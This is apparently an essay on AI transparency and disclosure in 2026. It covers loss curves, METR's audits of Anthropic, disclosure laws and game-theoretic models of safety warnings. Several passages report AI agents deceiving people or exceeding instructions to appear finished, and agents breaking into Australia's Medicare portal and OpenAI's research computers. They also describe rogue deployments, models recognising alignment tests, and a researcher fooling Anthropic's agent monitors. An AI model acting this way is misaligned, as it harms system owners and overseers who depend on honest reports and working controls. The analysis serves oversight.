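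How long the head start lasts depends on competitors as well as on Anthropic. By OpenAI's own measurement, its GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. OpenAI released it to the public 93 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, with safeguards so that criminals couldn't easily use all of that ability. An equally capable open-weight model would be worse for defenders, because anyone could remove its safeguards. In July, however, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking.

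A lead over the makers of open-weight models therefore gives defenders extra time. Mozilla was able to make hundreds of repairs in a few weeks. But open-source maintainers repaired only about 100 of the reported flaws a month between Garrity's check and November, and at that rate they would need more than three years to repair the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

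## What published results and safety reports reveal, and what they leave out

People who want companies to publish frontier results expect those results to show outsiders what the companies are building. The clearest success so far is a single chart that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, showing the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Companies rarely release such figures, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency".

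### OpenAI's loss record

Companies train chatbots in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. During reinforcement learning, or RL, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Pretraining loss measures only how well the model does in the first stage.

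To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it has not seen in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for that token is

−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and one that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. The average over the whole text is called log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains why the company's chief scientist cares so much about this number: he thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict, and that most other methods merely harness it.

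overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Two days after the release, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss record for METR. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line, which ends in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year on the second, roughly seven times as fast.

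Customers would have noticed OpenAI's models getting better, but they could not have told from the products that the source of the improvement had changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was much more capable. In those years, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from RL and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

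The chart doesn't show why the loss started to fall so fast. gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to exploit before. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it could keep accelerating if AI systems were doing much of the research. gw doesn't claim to know which is true, and outsiders would need more data to tell, such as the compute used for each model.

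Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same loss still got better over time, at 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). The figure may differ for proprietary models, but someone who tracks only loss could easily miss half of the progress.

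The measurement also uses a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so one company's loss can't be compared directly with another's. Only OpenAI has the test code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

OpenAI published the chart even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He hoped that companies would agree on shared limits based on such figures. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve and described it as "responding in kind". He agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, partly because it doesn't depend on RL. The exchange is some of the best evidence in favor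 of publishing such results, because one company's disclosure prompted another and within two weeks outsiders had a rough idea of progress at two of the leading developers.

### What a proof tells outsiders about the model

Mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs from the autumn of 2026 without trusting the company, but they can't do the same with its loss chart. Where the proof-checking program Lean has accepted the central theorem, little doubt remains. The results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture show that an AI system can do original mathematics at the highest level.

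But a solved problem shows only the least a system can do, while most safety questions concern the most it can do, such as whether it could carry out a company's research without human help. This is hard to establish even with access to the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

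Right answers are also unusually easy to recognise in mathematics. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. A company could therefore publish a series of famous theorems from a model that was still bad at deciding what research to do. Someone who judged the model by its theorems would overestimate its ability to make those decisions, and might underestimate other abilities, such as hacking, about which the company had published nothing.

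The proofs don't reveal much about training either. A model could produce the same proof because of better pretraining, more RL on mathematics, more computing power for each problem, or many more attempts. The statistics that OpenAI published in October help assess the last two explanations but not the first two. A few labelled points on the loss chart gave outsiders a better clue to the origin of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof than the proof itself did. From the labels, gw guesses that it was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased model with the same pretraining. If so, the breakthrough came from a model on the steep part of the curve.

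### What evaluators found inside four companies

A proof does not help readers judge how a model behaves on other tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, addressed this question. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how their staff used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. It also found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept it going against a serious attempt to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue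 deployments to become much more plausible within months. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July made that warning look timely, though they were not quite what METR had described.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents with modest effort. But if the software had also been reading the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which need to reason in readable text to solve hard problems, would find this very difficult to do. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from Anthropic's published results, because the test required access to its internal systems.

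The companies kept a good deal of control. They decided on the redactions, and METR had to justify each question in advance, which is a handicap because evaluators often don't know what to ask until they have seen something odd. Still, METR thinks the exercise was a much better way to assess misalignment than the usual test of a single system just before its release. It covered everything the companies were using at the time, whether or not they planned to sell it.

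### Anthropic's redactions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI doing AI research, and METR (2026) judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of a model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published. Readers without METR's contacts couldn't tell whether that evidence was better than the survey.

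Anthropic then let METR see much more. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training metrics, compute figures, forecasts for a future model and the test scores of unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those unreleased models.

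METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets side by side. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

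The public wording left out the doubt, though it wasn't false. The omission matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is close to the point at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra caution. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that point, when the private report suggested it was about to reach it or already had.

In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October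 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the speed of progress, could explain the scores of the public models but not those of the unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. Outsiders could check the trend this way only because METR had been able to publish the scores.

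Readers couldn't check the explanation in the same way. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. No one attributed that to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from RL. METR itself believes that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it bases its judgement about October 2026 partly on evidence that readers can't see, so they can't determine whether RL explains Anthropic's speedup.

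METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

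The assessment still made AI development more transparent. It gave the public an independent estimate, with a stated range of error, where previously they had Anthropic's word that research was not yet twice as fast. METR also identified where evidence was missing. But the public had to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, whether the acceleration would continue.

### Incidents that came to light months later

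Companies have also been slow to tell people about accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

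On 19 July, several OpenAI agents gained access to the company's research computers during a test of hacking ability. LessWrong users were sharing OpenAI's brief report on the breach in November, when dprkay posted a link to it. The breach didn't obviously harm anyone outside OpenAI, so a late report is nearly as useful to safety researchers as an early one. Australia's case is different because the owner of a computer system needs to know about a break-in quickly to find out what the intruder saw and close the hole.

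In the summer of 2026, governments were deciding how to regulate AI agents, and Australia had to do so without knowing that an agent had entered its health system. A company that publishes its successes within days and its accidents after several months gives officials too favourable a picture, even if everything it publishes is true.

### What the laws require

Four laws require large developers to disclose some safety information, or soon will. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

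| Law | What developers must disclose | When | Are unreleased models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework; a public report on each new frontier model; critical safety incidents, to the state | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Partly: the framework must deal with internal use, and the state receives summaries of the developer's assessments of that risk |
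| New York, RAISE Act | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents, to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | Largely as in California, whose law was the model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California, plus an independent audit | Audits every year from 2028 | Audits are due each year whether or not the developer releases anything |
| EU AI Act | A public summary of the training data; risk assessments and serious incidents, to regulators | Incidents "without undue delay" | Disputed, because the Act exempts research and testing before release |

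Officials learn much more than the public under these laws. California keeps the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk confidential, and from 2027 will publish only anonymous totals once a year. A regulator can still act on a confidential report, and secrecy avoids giving the details to competitors or hackers. But it also prevents outside scientists from checking a company's reasoning.

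SB 53 also allows a developer to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security by redacting the documents it must publish. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Anthropic could therefore probably omit from a compulsory report much of what it removed from METR's voluntary one.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, and the deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours apply only to incidents that meet it. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a break-in at a health insurance portal had only minor effects, it would apparently not qualify.

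The AI Futures Project's objection to release-based rules applies to California's model reports. It applies less to the summaries of internal risk, but only the state sees those. It is less clear whether the objection applies in Europe. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests from which AI agents escaped that year. If they are right, the Act doesn't apply to some of the most worrying incidents so far.

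More laws are requiring AI companies to disclose information, while the companies are volunteering less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the questions in between. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their compute, and how people used the models after release.

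IBM doesn't make frontier models, so it has fewer secrets that competitors would want. The index also focuses on the models that companies sell, so a developer could get a high score without disclosing anything about a stronger model that its employees had been using for months.

### Disclosure that companies can't edit

OpenAI published its loss record voluntarily and does not have to update it. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily. Such disclosures have taught outsiders a great deal, but a company is most likely to stop making them when the news is bad or the competition is close, which is when outsiders most need the information. A legal duty to publish solves only part of this problem, because the company still writes the document.

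Evaluators can offer a more independent view if they control their own conclusions. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In the November assessment, METR had sole control of its conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. This right is modest but valuable, because readers who know that evidence is missing can better judge how much to trust the rest.

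METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access to their models, which they let it use for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. The other three, written without any company involvement, were all about Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. An evaluator that offended an American company could lose access to that company's next model, and the company might find another evaluator that asked easier questions.

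Compulsory audits would remove that threat. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require them annually. How much they help will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on how much of their findings the public can see. The first audits are more than a year away, which is a long time at the current pace of development.

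Congress could act sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's assessment, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. Legislators could study the evidence in private without rivals learning anything, which would answer McCandlish's objection to publication fairly well as long as nobody leaked the material. A subpoena would also let people with power over the company see why METR was worried, although few members of Congress could interpret training metrics without expert help.

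Employees are another source of information that a company can't easily control. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for internal reports. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out many of the engineers who might notice something wrong. It would also help little if, as Kokotajlo fears, only a few dozen people knew about the most powerful system and nearly all of them had approved it.

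Even an auditor with complete access would have trouble interpreting safety tests. In November 2026 METR published a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well because it is being tested, so a good published score is weaker evidence than it seems. Auditors therefore also need to examine what models have done in ordinary work inside the company, and only the company has records of that work.

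## What a disclosure tells competitors

What a developer publishes can help its competitors in three ways. They may learn that something is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their money. They may learn how the developer did it. If they can use the model, they can also train one of their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

News that something is possible helps competitors most when they doubted it. A company that has worked on an idea for a year without success can't tell whether the idea is hopeless or just needs another year. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models this problem mathematically. Two firms work on a two-stage project, and neither knows whether the first stage has a solution. Research costs money, so a firm gives up if it goes long enough without solving the first stage or hearing that its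 rival has. A firm that solves the first stage early publishes to secure the reward for being first, but one that solves it late keeps quiet because it hopes its rival is about to give up.

Large AI companies are already committed to AI, but they have to choose between methods. OpenAI's o1 was informative for that choice because researchers had only wondered whether its method would work, and o1 showed that it did. When a model built in the usual way gets a slightly better test score, rivals learn little that they couldn't have guessed.

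Learning a rival's method saves a competitor failed experiments, but how many depends on what is disclosed. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. According to an article translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the security researcher Aaron Turner thought this would help adversaries copy America's advantage sooner. That seems exaggerated, because Claude Code is the program through which people use the model, so its code can help a competitor build a similar tool but not train a similar model.

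Distilling a model requires a great many of its answers, and a published proof is only one. A company that announces a result but withholds the model shows rivals what is possible while giving them almost nothing to train on. Chinese commentators noticed this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One wrote that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model, "but it's telling you exactly how strong that model is". Another, at the business publication Founder Park, predicted that if companies stopped selling their best models, weaker competitors would be unable to distil them and would find it harder to learn how they worked.

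### When everyone has the same methods

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined how publication would affect the development of superintelligence. Google, Facebook and other large developers still published much of their research at the time. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.

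A disclosure that helps competitors catch up could make the leader less safe. Suppose researchers can't design the controls for a superintelligent system until the rest of it works, and then need another six months. A leader less than six months ahead couldn't finish that work without losing first place. Or suppose a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead could use the safe system and stay in first place. Bostrom adds that in a large enough group of competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

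Aschenbrenner and Amodei make much the same argument for a lead. Its weakness, which Bostrom's version shares, is that the leader may not use its lead to improve safety.

Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders are especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also favours openness about a project's goals, since competitors who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to cut corners on safety. He is less sure about publishing capabilities, which helps society prepare and lets a government see when to intervene, but may also intensify the race.

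His main objection is to publishing methods and code in the final stages. Earlier publication does less harm, because the ideas would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive later. But if it can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI has roughly followed this pattern, since openness was part of its brand when it began, but by 2024 it was keeping the methods behind o1 secret.

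The United States now has several times as much computing power as China, so Bostrom's assumption that computing power is fairly widely distributed between countries is outdated. If American companies published all their methods, their chips would still give them a large advantage over Chinese companies, though methods that save computing power would be very useful in China. The leading American company would have much less protection from the next American company, which also has plenty of chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's margin over its nearest rival limits how careful it can be without losing the lead. Publishing methods could therefore make the leader less careful even if China gained little.

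### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

Even a safety warning can reveal capability, because a laboratory that warns people about its model's hacking skills also suggests that the model is very good. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines when such a warning leads a competitor to hurry.

In Ding's model, a laboratory knows whether its tests have found a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced, and its only rival knows neither. The laboratory can't invent a danger, but if it has found one, it can publish a warning with proof or stay silent. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing software. It doesn't mention the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories, so the rival can treat the warning as evidence that the laboratory is advanced.

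The rival sees only whether there is a warning. It can then keep to its planned schedule, as it would without any news, or speed up, perhaps by starting a training run early. Proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive because the rival now knows that doing so is riskier. But the rival will still speed up if it is confident enough that the laboratory is advanced, since it then has more to gain by catching up quickly.

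The following made-up numbers fit Ding's formulas:

- Of all dangerous findings, 60% come from advanced laboratories (*q* = 0.6).
- Speeding up is worthwhile for the rival if it sees at least a 50% chance that the laboratory is advanced (*u* = 0.5).
- If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 (*K*<sub>H</sub>) and a less advanced one loses 2 (*K*<sub>L</sub>).
- A warning costs the laboratory something between 0 and 15 (*C* = 15), with every amount equally likely. The cost covers work such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers.
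- A warning brings the laboratory a benefit *b*, which includes its own protection from an accident and any outside reward.

If the rival responds to a share *x* of warnings by speeding up, a laboratory will warn when the cost of warning is below *b* − *Kx*, which has probability (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*. Advanced laboratories warn less often because they have a more valuable lead to lose.

Suppose that *b* is 3. If the rival never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would report 20% of their dangerous findings. A warning would then have a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose 4 and gain only 3 by warning, so it would never warn. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

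The outcome therefore lies in between, where exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival is indifferent between its two options. It speeds up after a share *b*/*b*† of warnings, where

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*) = 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2/0.1 = 8.

At *b* = 3 that share is 37.5%. Advanced laboratories report 10% of their dangerous findings, and less advanced ones report 15%.

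If a government paid laboratories to warn, *b* would rise to 6. If the rival still sped up after 37.5% of warnings, advanced laboratories would report 30% of their findings and less advanced ones 35%. About 56% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would want to speed up more often. As it did, fewer advanced laboratories would warn, until they again made up half of those that did. At that point, the rival would speed up after 75% of warnings, advanced laboratories would report 20% of their findings, and less advanced ones would report 30%.

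The subsidy has doubled the number of warnings, from 12 to 24 for every 100 dangerous findings, but it has quadrupled the number that make the rival speed up, from 4.5 to 18. A government that studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the warnings would be as accurate as before and come from the same mix of laboratories.

The subsidy's effect on safety depends on how much good the warnings do. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 4. With those figures, the average warning lowers the risk by 1.5 points when *b* is 3. When *b* is 6, the harm from the faster rival cancels the benefit, and a larger subsidy would make the average warning increase the risk.

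In Ding's model, a laboratory that gets no outside reward for a warning gives one only if the protection outweighs the added danger from its rival, because the laboratory would suffer from an accident too. Its voluntary warnings therefore always reduce the risk. Real companies may get outside rewards, such as publicity. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". If that was even partly right, Anthropic's decision to warn isn't proof that the warning made people safer.

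### Telling defenders in confidence

Ding also considers a laboratory that can warn defenders without its rival finding out. Suppose a public warning is worth 6 to the laboratory and a confidential one is worth 5, because it reaches fewer defenders. The last column of the table shows the results with this option.

| | *b* = 3, public only | *b* = 6, public only | *b* = 6, with a confidential option |
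|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that advanced laboratories report | 10% | 20% | 33% (24% publicly, 9% in confidence) |
| Findings that less advanced laboratories report | 15% | 30% | 37% (all publicly) |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Rival's belief, after a public warning, that the laboratory is advanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rival now has to react less often. An advanced laboratory gains only 1 more by going public than by reporting in confidence. If the rival sped up after more than 25% of public warnings, the laboratory would expect to lose more than that by going public. Every advanced laboratory would then report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. Defenders and the public both hear about more dangers than before.

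This is the most useful result in the paper, because it suggests that a government could encourage warnings without making the race much worse by rewarding confidential reports as well as public ones. But the result depends on confidential reports staying confidential. A report to dozens of software companies would be hard to hide from a well-connected competitor.

### What the model leaves out

Ding assumes that the rival could go faster than its normal pace. Kokotajlo believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and if he is right, a warning can't speed them up much. Companies probably have some slack, since they can move staff and chips between projects, but outsiders don't know how much.

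The rival must also think it can still catch up, because a warning would discourage it if the laboratory's lead looked too big to overcome. The model leaves out spies, rumours and published test scores, so the rival can learn about the laboratory's progress only from whether the laboratory warns or stays silent. In reality, rivals often know a good deal already, so a warning changes their beliefs less.

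The fixed 50% belief also depends on having a single rival with a single threshold. Ding shows that if rivals' costs vary, a subsidy raises the belief somewhat, but warnings and the rivals' reactions to them still increase together. This joint increase is fairly robust within the theory, but its real-world size is unknown because nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI companies.

### Responses to Mythos

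Ding's first case is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A week later OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security workers access to less restricted models, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests about hacking. Willison (2026) said it appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) shows that the programme began in February and GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of an existing model. OpenAI may have brought its announcement forward, but giving defenders more access isn't the kind of reaction that makes an accident more likely in Ding's model.

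Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Willison linked to the results on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could not have planned and trained a frontier model in that time, so it must have done most of the work earlier. The Decoder reported that AISI saw the result as part of a trend in which hacking ability is a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. OpenAI would probably have reached this level in the spring of 2026 even if Anthropic had said nothing.

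The most explicit response came from 360, a large Chinese cybersecurity firm. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a system for finding software flaws and said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". Quartz (2026) reported that he considered the system equal to Mythos, although he admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up the difference with its own security data and automated tools. The company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105.

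The speech was clearly a reaction to Mythos, but the technology was older. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that 360 had been talking for months about an AI agent that had found close to 1,000 flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that the system also helped 360 win a hacking contest. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought the system didn't yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. Microsoft credited other researchers with one of the flaws 360 claimed. 360 sells security software, so it has a good reason to present its existing work as the answer to a famous American model.

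ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be doing something closer to what Ding describes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* reports that the company is training a model with up to 10 trillion weights, which could be nearly as large as Mythos. But companies have been building increasingly large models for years, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's announcement prompted this one.

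Anthropic's announcement also gave China a reason to respond that isn't in Ding's model. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies were completely excluded from Project Glasswing and would have to find and repair the flaws themselves. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* describes a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos as a weapon and resented having no access to it even for ordinary work. In Ding's model a warning helps all defenders, but here many Chinese defenders received the warning without access to the tool. They would want a similar tool even if they learned nothing about how far ahead Anthropic was.

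These responses don't establish that the warning sped anyone up. Ding acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its schedule. Anthropic also published test scores with the warning, so competitors could see how capable the model was rather than infer it. And Amodei expected Chinese developers and open-source models to reach the same level within 6 to 12 months. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much the announcement contributed.

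### The Navier–Stokes rumour

There is better evidence that news of a rival's progress affected OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In response, it set its new internal model to work on all the open ones. The group of agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof, with around 10,000 working at once, finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

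The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but not the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had launched a very large effort partly because of a success that hadn't happened. A false rumour can evidently have much the same effect as a real disclosure, so a company can't be sure that staying silent will keep its rivals from reacting.

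But OpenAI gives a second reason for the effort. It had been training the new model since 28 August and had seen its abilities suddenly improve. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems within weeks anyway.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI learned from the rumour only that a solution might be possible, or also got a hint of a method. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI already had a team on the problem and, after learning of the pair's work, concentrated on "forcing", a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The pair had been studying that version. OpenAI says that nobody there, human or AI, saw the pair's work before they published it, and that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem.

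The case shows that a competitor can react to news of progress within a day. It doesn't show that a safety warning would have the same effect, because the rumour contained no warning and no evidence of danger. OpenAI moved computing power to a mathematics project for several days, which is also different from training its next model sooner. Ding chose these two cases because something happened afterwards, and nobody has counted the announcements that competitors ignored. A proper test would compare many companies' plans just before and after a disclosure, but those plans are secret.

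### How much secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb

Competitors can also learn from what a country stops publishing, as the secrecy around the atomic bomb shows. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases the bomb's energy. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In early 1942 he looked through Western journals for responses to his discovery and found almost nothing on fission. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

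By the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies in London had sent Moscow the conclusions of a secret British study, which found that an atomic bomb was feasible. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first test, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

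American secrecy may have worked better against Germany, which had no comparable spies in the project. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, got a misleading result, probably because his graphite was impure, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project had many other problems, but a published measurement would have corrected the mistake.

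On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released an official account of its atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wanted citizens to understand the weapon well enough to judge policy on it, much as people now want AI companies to publish frontier results. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted to show its scientists what they could and couldn't discuss. The Smyth Report described the main ways of producing material for a bomb, but left out most of the engineering and didn't explain how the plutonium bomb worked.

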